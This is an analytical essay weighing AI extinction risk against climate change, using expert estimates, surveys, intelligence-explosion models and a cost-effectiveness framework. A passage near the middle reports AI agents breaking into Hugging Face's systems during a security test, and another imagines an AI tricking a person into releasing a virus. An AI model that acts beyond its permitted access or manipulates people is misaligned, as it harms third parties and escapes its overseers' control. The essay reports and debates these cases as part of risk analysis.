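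Scientists are less sure how much damage a given amount of warming would do. Günther Thallinger of the insurer Allianz has warned that at around 3°C insurers would stop covering many disasters and governments could not afford to bail people out. That is an informed judgement about how markets and governments would behave, and it cannot be confirmed by physics. Luke Kemp (2023), a researcher on global catastrophes, argues that many ecological risks look worse the more people learn about them. His best evidence is how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, has revised its "reasons for concern" from one assessment to the next. Expected warming has fallen since the 4°C projections, but the expected harm from each degree has risen, so the fall in projected temperatures alone does not show how much safer the world has become.

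### Could climate change end humanity?

Stokes called climate change an existential threat, but people use the phrase loosely. The Jakarta Post's *Glimpses of hope from the UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General applied it to climate change, unchecked AI and income inequality at the General Assembly in September 2026. A flood that kills thousands of people is not evidence of an existential risk in the strict sense. Kennedy Mbeva of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Gizmodo, in *Is climate change an existential threat*, that researchers also use the term "catastrophic risk" for extreme impacts short of the end of humanity.

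*Endgame Philosophy* criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom for defining existential risk so strictly that a disaster causing mass suffering does not qualify if humanity survives it. This is a fair complaint about priorities, since a disaster that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history. But people can try to prevent such a disaster without calling it existential, and widening the definition would not make extinction from warming any more likely. *Existential Change* argues, more usefully, that it is a mistake to ask whether climate change is or isn't an existential risk, because the answer is a matter of likelihood.

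In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst cases. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a quarter of humanity, about two billion people today, and severely disrupts critical systems such as the food supply.

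Most of those people could die from the indirect effects of warming rather than from heat itself. Suppose drought ruins the harvest in several exporting countries in the same year. They ban exports, the price of bread triples elsewhere, and a government falls. Its neighbours then fight over water or refugees, and the war wrecks the ports through which food aid would have come. Each step makes the next more likely and leaves people less able to cope with it. Kemp and colleagues called this a risk cascade and wanted researchers to study such chains, which models of temperature alone omit.

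*Climate Endgame* also warned that, with high emissions and continued population growth, some two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied in the same journal that such emissions scenarios had become implausible and that researchers already gave extreme cases plenty of attention. The two billion figure does depend on an unlikely path, but the range of projections shows that lower emissions do not rule out 3°C of warming. The larger weakness of *Climate Endgame* is that it describes how a catastrophe might happen without estimating how likely it is. People make the same complaint about AI risk. The few who have estimated the chance of human extinction from climate change tend to get very low numbers. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential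 Risks From Climate Change* describes it as very near zero.

Other worst cases involve tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. A 2022 review in Science by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would probably pass theirs at about 1.5°C. The Amazon rainforest might follow at around 3.5°C. But the ice would take centuries or millennia to melt, and the forum post *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* accordingly treats sea-level rise as no existential risk in the near term. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches people at almost any mental task.)

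In Harlan's article, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote a book about existential risk, says he thinks AI is a greater danger to humanity's survival than climate change. Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen, who studies the limits of the Earth's systems, says most human progress since the Stone Age has taken place within a narrow band of temperatures, and nobody can be sure that people would thrive at two or three degrees above it. She also says humans could lose control of warming, as others fear they could lose control of AI.

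She had feedbacks in mind. When Arctic sea ice melts, it exposes dark water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. Suppose that each degree of warming causes another 0.4 degrees in this way. Those 0.4 degrees cause another 0.16, and so on:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 degrees

The warming grows by two thirds and then stops. It would run away only if each degree caused at least one more, and climate scientists see almost no chance that human emissions could cause this. The standard projections already include many feedbacks. So if Richardson meant runaway warming, the science doesn't support her, but if she meant that some changes will continue after emissions stop, she is right, because an ice sheet past its tipping point will go on shrinking.

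That is a real loss of control, but it differs from the one AI researchers worry about. A rising sea does not adapt when people build a wall, and people have generations to move away from it. A highly capable AI with the wrong goal might work against each attempt to correct it, perhaps within days. This difference doesn't make such an AI likely, but it does explain how Ord can accept everything Richardson says about uncertainty and still think AI is more likely than climate change to end humanity.

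### Are known remedies a reason to put climate first?

Harlan notes that solar power and electric cars are proven and widely available, whereas nobody yet has a solution to the danger from AI. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, admits that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.

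Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge. This distinction complicates the argument for favouring climate change because effort spent on a solvable problem is less likely to be wasted. At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, 82 countries pressed for a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but the final package didn't include one, India Today NE reports. The delegates who blocked the plan already knew about global warming, so a speech by Musk would not have told them anything new.

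However, a tech leader can do more than give speeches. Someone has to build political will, and a billionaire with access to presidents could lobby for the plan that failed in Belém. The reply shows that climate change has little need for another person to raise the alarm, but it may still need allies who can change votes.

Hopkins's distinction also oversimplifies AI risk. Governments could address that risk without any new discovery by forbidding companies to build more powerful systems. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls for an international ban of this kind. Such a ban would be hard to agree on and enforce, but so is a phase-out of fossil fuels. In both cases, people know how to stop making the danger worse but lack the will. But for AI, they also lack a safe way to keep most of the benefits. Solar panels can replace much of the power from a coal plant, whereas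 nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that people could safely control.

### Is AI catastrophe only conjecture?

Sinders told Musk that the future he feared was "never going to happen" and that robots would never think like humans. She gave no argument strong enough to justify "never", and AI need not think like a human to be dangerous. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) argues more carefully that today's language models may never become AGI, that the leap to human extinction is larger still, and that people should distrust "hypotheticals stacked on hypotheticals". The structure of this objection is sound. If a catastrophe requires four independent steps, each with an even chance, its probability is about 6%. But showing that the probability is negligible requires some estimate for each step, and the steps may not be independent.

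Harlan adds that even the boldest predictions of extinction often don't explain how it would happen. A rogue system might use an engineered microbe or nuclear weapons, or it might kill more slowly by taking over infrastructure and leaving people without food and medicine. People who predict extinction can reply that a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But the beginner can be sure because he knows the champion's record, while it is still disputed whether AI will become that much more capable than people and hostile to their interests.

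Critics who call the climate danger real and the AI danger imaginary often compare the harm that climate change does now with the harm that AI might do later. But AI also does harm now. In July 2026 a Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians after its onboard chip had chosen the final target, according to The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). Three deaths do not establish the headline's claim, just as a heat wave does not establish that climate change will end civilization. Climate change probably does far more harm than AI at present, but deaths in 2026 are weak evidence of whether either could cause human extinction.

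A certain harm can also be smaller than an uncertain one. Suppose a town has a road junction that kills two people every year, and a dam above it has a 1% chance each year of bursting and killing 10,000. Nobody has ever died because of the dam, but its expected harm is 100 deaths a year, fifty times that of the junction. If the town cannot afford to fix both, it should repair the dam first. That conclusion relies on engineers knowing that the chance is 1%. The essay calling for a ban does not establish the probability of extinction before arguing that preventing it should override every other aim, because nothing else matters if humanity is gone. By that reasoning, even a far-fetched route to extinction would take priority over malaria.

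Waiting for proof is risky too, as climate campaigners know. Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, accuses liberals of treating AI the way the right once treated global warming. The charge is partly unfair, because the forecast of an AI catastrophe has no theory behind it comparable to the measurements and well-tested physics that climate deniers reject. But when Bill McKibben published *The End of Nature* in 1989, most of the harm from warming was also a forecast, and a government that waited for deaths before acting would have waited for decades. AI may leave less time to act. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* warns climate researchers that dangers from technology could arrive sooner than many effects of warming.

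In his newsletter essay *A human environmentalism*, McKibben still calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced. He also thinks the possibility of AI killing billions of people is a good reason to "pull the plug on this technology".

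## How likely is each catastrophe, and can they be compared?

McKibben fears both dangers, but a leader who must choose between them needs some idea of how likely each one is. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI or global warming from which to calculate the odds, so the numbers people quote are judgements.

### From Ord's book to the latest surveys

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Both figures include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. For AI, Ord started from roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost everything within the century, then judged how likely people were to lose control of them. For climate change, he knew of no plausible route to extinction but allowed for routes that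 scientists had missed. He warned that each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely to cause the catastrophe.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. The median AI expert put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months but hardly changed each other's minds. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Underestimating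 AI's progress in mathematics does not show that the forecasters also underestimated the risk of people losing control of AI.

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less.

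The question in the 2023 round of the AI survey covered both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power. Readers often take figures from such questions to be about extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

A more recent comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel about the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe related to AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

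With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause and attributed about two thirds of the danger to AI. The remaining third covers climate change, nuclear war, natural pandemics and everything else. With slow progress, AI's share falls to roughly 30%, and these forecasts no longer show whether AI or climate change is the greater danger.

### Where the 10 to 25% came from

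The 10 to 25% figure for AI catastrophe that spread in September 2026 probably goes back to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him giving those odds that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate covered both failures of the AI itself and misuse by people, organizations and states. He gave no date, and a catastrophe on that scale would not necessarily kill everyone. Bhattacharya and Bera later repeated the figure, but as the chance that AI would destabilize civilization "and even end all human life" in about a decade.

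Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade". Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. The next decade runs to 2036, but a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed it to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote 2030. Spreading the same 10% over four years instead of ten makes the yearly risk two and a half times as high.

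Others gave higher estimates in interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. The nonprofit that conducted the interviews acknowledges that it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Irving gave no time frame. He adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

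Even one person's estimate of AI risk can vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, at 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists him at 50%. Hinton has said that the higher number is closer to his own judgement and that he lowers it to allow for colleagues who worry less. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also lists Musk at 10 to 30% and Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%.

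### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the spread in estimates comes from who answers. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, organizers asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% for the audience and 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of researchers may also over-represent those who are optimistic about AI's potential. That could raise or lower the survey estimates, since someone who expects AI to become powerful may also expect it to become dangerous.

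Selection cannot explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar jobs also disagree. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and some said nobody knew enough to give a number.

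The forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one happened. People also disagree about how software could kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a highly capable system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that this would only work if the sequence, temperature and order of assembly were all right. That is a good reason to expect any one attempt to fail, but it is less reassuring if the system can make many attempts or learn from each failure.

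Someone who puts the chance of extinction as high as 5% can still worry more about other AI risks, such as deepfakes. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern.

### How large a risk would equal road deaths?

The World Health Organization estimated that road crashes killed 1.19 million people in 2021. An extinction risk equals that in expected harm when:

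yearly probability × 8 billion = 1.19 million

yearly probability ≈ 0.00015, or 0.015%

That is about 1 in 6,700 a year, or roughly 1.5% over a century. The break-even point is lower for smaller harms. It is about 0.003% a year for the 250,000 yearly deaths that the World Health Organization forecast from climate change, and about 1 in 80 million a year for the 100 or so yearly deaths that Full Self-Driving would add if it were twice as deadly as ordinary driving.

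The next table spreads each estimate evenly over the period it covers and multiplies it by the number of people who would die, assuming a constant population of 8 billion. It omits the answers to AI Impacts' main question because that question has no deadline.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI | 0.1% | up to 8 million |
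| Ord, existential catastrophe from climate change | 0.001% | up to 80,000 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction from AI | 0.005% | 390,000 |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction from AI | 0.04% | 3.1 million |
| Experts in 2026, AI kills over 10% of people, slow progress | 0.03% | at least 220,000 |
| Experts in 2026, AI kills over 10% of people, rapid progress | 0.14% | at least 1.1 million |
| Hubinger, extinction from AI | over 1% | over 80 million |

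Some of the AI estimates are higher than the figure for road deaths and some are lower, so a person could reasonably think that roads do more expected harm. But even the lowest AI estimate is about two thousand times the figure for Tesla's software. A critic who wants car software to come first because it does more harm would have to reject all of the AI estimates.

Ord's two figures overstate the gap between AI risk and climate change. His 80,000 covers only existential catastrophes, but most of the expected harm from warming probably comes from ordinary heat deaths and from famines or wars that humanity would survive. A full comparison would include these harms, as well as AI disasters that kill millions but not billions.

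The calculation also measures the size of a danger but not how much anyone can reduce it. Leaders need to compare marginal value, the good that the next dollar or hour would do. Governments know how to make roads safer, with speed limits, helmets and better junctions. If a programme could halve road deaths while the same money would cut AI risk by only a hundredth, the money should go to roads even if AI's expected harm were ten times as large.

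The calculation also excludes people who are not yet alive. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war prevents all future lives. He expected most people to think the opposite. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, extinction would prevent about 100 billion lives. Counting those lives the same as present ones lowers the break-even point with road deaths to about 0.001% a year.

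Other philosophers deny that anyone loses anything by never being born, so they think extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills. They can still consider AI worse than road crashes, because the first calculation did not count future people.

### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Shendruk objects that p(doom), slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, isn't based on data, and that a figure like 10% makes a wild claim sound scientific. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety researcher who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable. She is right that these estimates mostly aren't, since Hubinger's 10% could have been correct even if humanity survives to 2036.

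The same test wouldn't rule out an estimate of one in a million, though, so the objection counts against confident reassurance as much as against alarm. Refusing to name a number doesn't avoid the choice either, because a government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were too small or too hopeless to bother with.

People can also test parts of the forecast. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%. By 2050 we will know which estimate was closer, but skill at predicting accidents is only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

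A different worry is that huge stakes multiplied by guessed probabilities can justify anything. In a 2013 paper Nick Bostrom put the number of future lives that Earth alone could support at 10¹⁶ or more. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Almost any project might change the risk by that much. A philanthropist who followed this calculation would take money from malaria nets and give it to anyone with a far-fetched plan for saving humanity. In a similar case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. He can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however little you believe him.

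Some philosophers would therefore ignore probabilities below a threshold. But a company could then split one serious risk into a million risks that each fall below the threshold, and ignore them all.

A better reply is that most of the AI estimates aren't tiny. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and the break-even calculation for road deaths didn't count future generations. This supports worrying about AI, but it doesn't show that a particular speech or donation will help. One leader's effect on the risk may be as small as a voter's effect on a national election. Small contributions to a large effort can be worthwhile if they help, but with AI it can be uncertain whether they reduce the risk or increase it. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what others would do with AI, and the company then accelerated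 the race he was worried about.

### Is human-level AI still fifty years away?

Critics once dismissed the danger simply because human-level AI seemed far off. In 2017, Toby Walsh argued against Musk by citing a survey that put it at least 50 years away, in 2067 or later. Walsh also told Discover that he expected researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then.

His date was late but not extreme. In 2016 the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. An earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts' median moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

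These dates depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, and the group does not know why the two answers are so far apart. A smaller survey by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 used a less demanding definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of 103 researchers, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 52% also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

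The systems' actual performance is better evidence. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) tracks the length of task that the best AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Nobody can now cite a consensus of researchers that human-level AI is half a century away, although succeeding half the time is far from reliable and long test tasks don't cover all of human intelligence. The safeguards that Walsh expected don't exist yet, as Hubinger admitted when he said there was no plan for aligning superintelligence.

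Hinton once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away, but by 2023 he no longer did. In May of that year, just after he left Google, he said that AI might be "more urgent" than climate change. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* also quotes him calling climate change "a huge risk too" and saying he would not like to devalue it. He gave no probabilities. His reasons were that the danger was close and that nobody knew the remedy, whereas for the climate "you just stop burning carbon". These reasons support starting research on AI early, even if AI is not the larger danger.

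### Could AI speed up its own development?

How close the danger is depends partly on whether AI can do AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider whether automating this research could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors include Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also describe "tentative extrapolations" in which AI completes research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

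In the proposed feedback loop, better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better AI. But each new idea is harder to find than the last. The number r measures the balance between these two effects. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Chan and colleagues then work out what their average values would mean once AI did all the research. They assume that software improvements now double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months and that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take:

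4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth would take about five weeks.

They acknowledge how fragile this is. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The data come from years when computing power was also growing fast, which probably inflates the estimates of r. If the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to model size, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. Long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress. They call for urgent preparation but don't estimate the probability of extinction.

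In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press in November 2026, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues reject the argument. They hold that p(doom) is significant only if companies will soon build AGI, that this expectation is baseless, and that any rational estimate of p(doom) "should be minuscule". They object that Chan and colleagues never specify how research must progress to produce an explosion, and that unknown bottlenecks may lie ahead, such as the need for breakthroughs in cognitive science. In their view, AI's ability to write and debug code is hardly evidence that it will discover how to build AGI when its makers cannot.

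Hattiangadi and colleagues' doubts about acceleration have support. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off, and warns that new data may not settle the matter. But Hattiangadi and colleagues overstate their opponents' claim when they write that Chan's group predicts full automation by 2028. The group says only that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously".

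Hattiangadi and colleagues are less convincing about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They blame OpenAI, which had removed many safeguards and supervised the test poorly, and they compare the agents to a robot vacuum cleaner that does its task in a way its designers did not intend. They are right to blame OpenAI, and right that the agents need not have had human-like intentions. But a system can escape control without intending anything, and an AI system that can hack a company can do more damage than a vacuum cleaner can.

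The essay's main weakness is its inference from "nobody knows how to build AGI" to "the probability is minuscule". In 1939 nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb, and six years later the United States had one. Nobody knew how to build a commercial fusion plant in 1960 either, and nobody has built one since. Not knowing how to build something therefore doesn't justify near-certainty about whether it will be built. Hattiangadi and colleagues also call climate change an existential risk without holding it to the same standard, although how warming would cause human extinction is at least as unclear.

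Some invented but sceptical numbers illustrate how small a probability must be to count as "minuscule" here. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, a 5% chance of escaping control if it arrives, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it escapes, the chance of extinction is 0.1% over 20 years. That is 0.005% a year, or 400,000 expected deaths annually, which is a third of annual road deaths and more than the World Health Organization forecasts for climate change. Halving all three chances reduces the expected deaths to 50,000 a year, well below both.

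## Where would a leader's next hour or dollar do most good?

The next dollar may do more good on a smaller danger if so many people already work on the larger one that another dollar would add little, or if nobody knows how to reduce the larger one.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Holden Karnofsky developed a way to make this comparison around 2013, when he was working on a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives the history. The initials stand for importance, tractability (how easily extra effort makes progress) and neglectedness. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the three criteria into ratios, which 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, went on to use:

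- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When you multiply the three, both percentages cancel and you get the good done per extra dollar. The same formula works for hours.

Suppose problem A does 100 units of harm and already receives 100 units of money, while problem B does 20 units of harm and receives 1 unit. Both have a tractability of 0.1, meaning a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem. One more unit of money raises A's budget by 1% but doubles B's. The last column of the table shows what happens if B is much harder to solve.

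| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem B if harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Money it already receives | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Tractability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Budget increase from one more unit | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the problem that this solves | 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Harm removed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.08 |

If A and B are equally tractable, the next unit does twenty times as much good on B, even though A is five times as large. The unit does equal good on either if B's tractability is 0.005, a twentieth of A's. If B's tractability is lower than that, such as 0.004, the unit should go to A.

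The formula is exact only for small increases, and the extra unit would double B's budget. If every doubling solves the same share of the problem, the extra unit removes 20 × 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4 units of B's harm instead of 2. That is still about fourteen times the harm it would remove from A.

B should not receive all the money from then on, either. Each unit spent on B makes it less neglected, so the next unit does less good there. If A and B are equally tractable, the next unit does equal good on either once A has five times B's money. Someone who could redistribute all 101 units should therefore give about 84 to A and 17 to B.

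### When past spending is a poor guide

Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the easiest and most valuable work first, so later dollars achieve less. But if a region has 1,000 broken wells that each cost the same to repair and serve the same number of people, the 900th repair does as much good as the first, and past spending doesn't matter until every well is fixed.

Sometimes later dollars achieve more than earlier ones. A sea wall with a gap in it protects hardly anyone, so the money that closes the gap does most of the good. An international ban on more powerful AI could be similar, because it might achieve little if it left out one country with a leading AI company. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed a variant of the framework for such cases that replaces neglectedness with leverage, which describes how the work already done affects the value of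 more.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. *Evaluation frameworks* makes the broader criticism that all three factors are only a proxy for what donors care about, the effect of their money. I think this is right, so a leader with a direct estimate of that effect should use it. A carmaker who knows that a $5 million software fix will prevent ten fatal crashes doesn't need to ask how neglected road safety is.

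Direct estimates are rare for large and uncertain dangers, and tractability is the hardest factor to judge. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually varies less than people suppose. For example, if each doubling of resources solves an equal share of a problem, a problem that takes ten doublings to solve needs about a thousand times its present budget, and one that takes a single doubling needs twice its budget. But each doubling solves a tenth of the larger problem, so it is still a tenth as tractable as the smaller one.

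One exception the essay allows is a problem that nobody has a feasible plan for solving. Aligning superintelligence is such a problem if Hubinger is right that no plan exists. But the exception doesn't cover other work that might reduce AI risk, such as protecting laboratories against theft or screening orders for the DNA of dangerous viruses. A leader should therefore judge the tractability of each project rather than of "AI risk" as a whole. Some projects may even make the problem worse, as Musk's support for OpenAI perhaps did.

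### How much money goes to each danger?

The research group Climate Policy Initiative (2026) counted just over $2 trillion of climate finance in 2024 and estimates about $2.1 trillion for 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Buchner, says the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035. Current funding is far below that, but the formula depends on what the next dollar adds, not on the size of the shortfall.

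The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) describes the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest by far. It gave about $1 billion to roughly a dozen causes in 2025, and is more than doubling its AI safety donations in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had directed $266 million to reducing AI risk by June 2026, up from $89 million at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

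A deliberately generous estimate puts funding for AI risk at about $2.5 billion. It counts everything Coefficient gave in 2025 and everything the OpenAI Foundation plans to give, and assumes Longview keeps up its pace for the rest of the year. Climate finance is about 800 times as large. If AI and climate change were expected to do equal harm, climate change would have to be about 800 times as tractable for the next dollar to do more good there.

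That ratio makes AI safety look more neglected than it is, because the two totals measure different things. Climate finance includes $332 billion that households spent on products such as electric cars and heat pumps, although a family that buys an electric car is also paying for transport. The AI total leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe. It would be fairer for a philanthropist to compare donations to each cause, and for a leader who gives speeches to compare the lobbying on each.

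Neglectedness also varies within a problem. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) traces $1.9 trillion of 2024 climate finance to cutting emissions and only $64 billion to adaptation, which means protecting people from the warming that happens anyway. The least-developed countries received $36 billion for both purposes combined, 21% less than the year before, while China received $737 billion. So even if climate work as a whole has plenty of money, a better river gauge in a poor country belongs to a much less well-funded area than another solar farm in China.

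AI safety may also become less neglected. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support $37 billion to $100 billion of spending a year, though only part of that would reach AI safety. If the field's budget grew tenfold and its tractability stayed the same, another dollar would do a tenth as much good as it does now.

### What can this leader change that others cannot?

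The formula so far treats every dollar and hour alike, but leaders have different powers. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recalls ordering the company to embrace the internet thirty years ago. He explains that such a change is relatively easy for a company because one person is in charge, whereas "there is no CEO who sets the world's climate priorities".

A carmaker's chief executive can order a change to her company's software. The head of an AI company can delay a training run until someone has tested the system. Neither can order a government to close its coal plants. Suppose the carmaker's chief executive can spend a free month either on a software fix that will prevent 20 deaths or on lobbying for a climate treaty that would prevent 100,000. If her lobbying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the treaty passes, it prevents 10 deaths in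 expectation, and she should fix the software. If she is a friend of the president and the chance is 1 in 1,000, it prevents 100, and she should lobby.

Economists would also ask who else could do each job, an idea they call comparative advantage. If a climate charity can lobby nearly as well as the carmaker, and nobody else can order the software fix, she should leave the lobbying to the charity.

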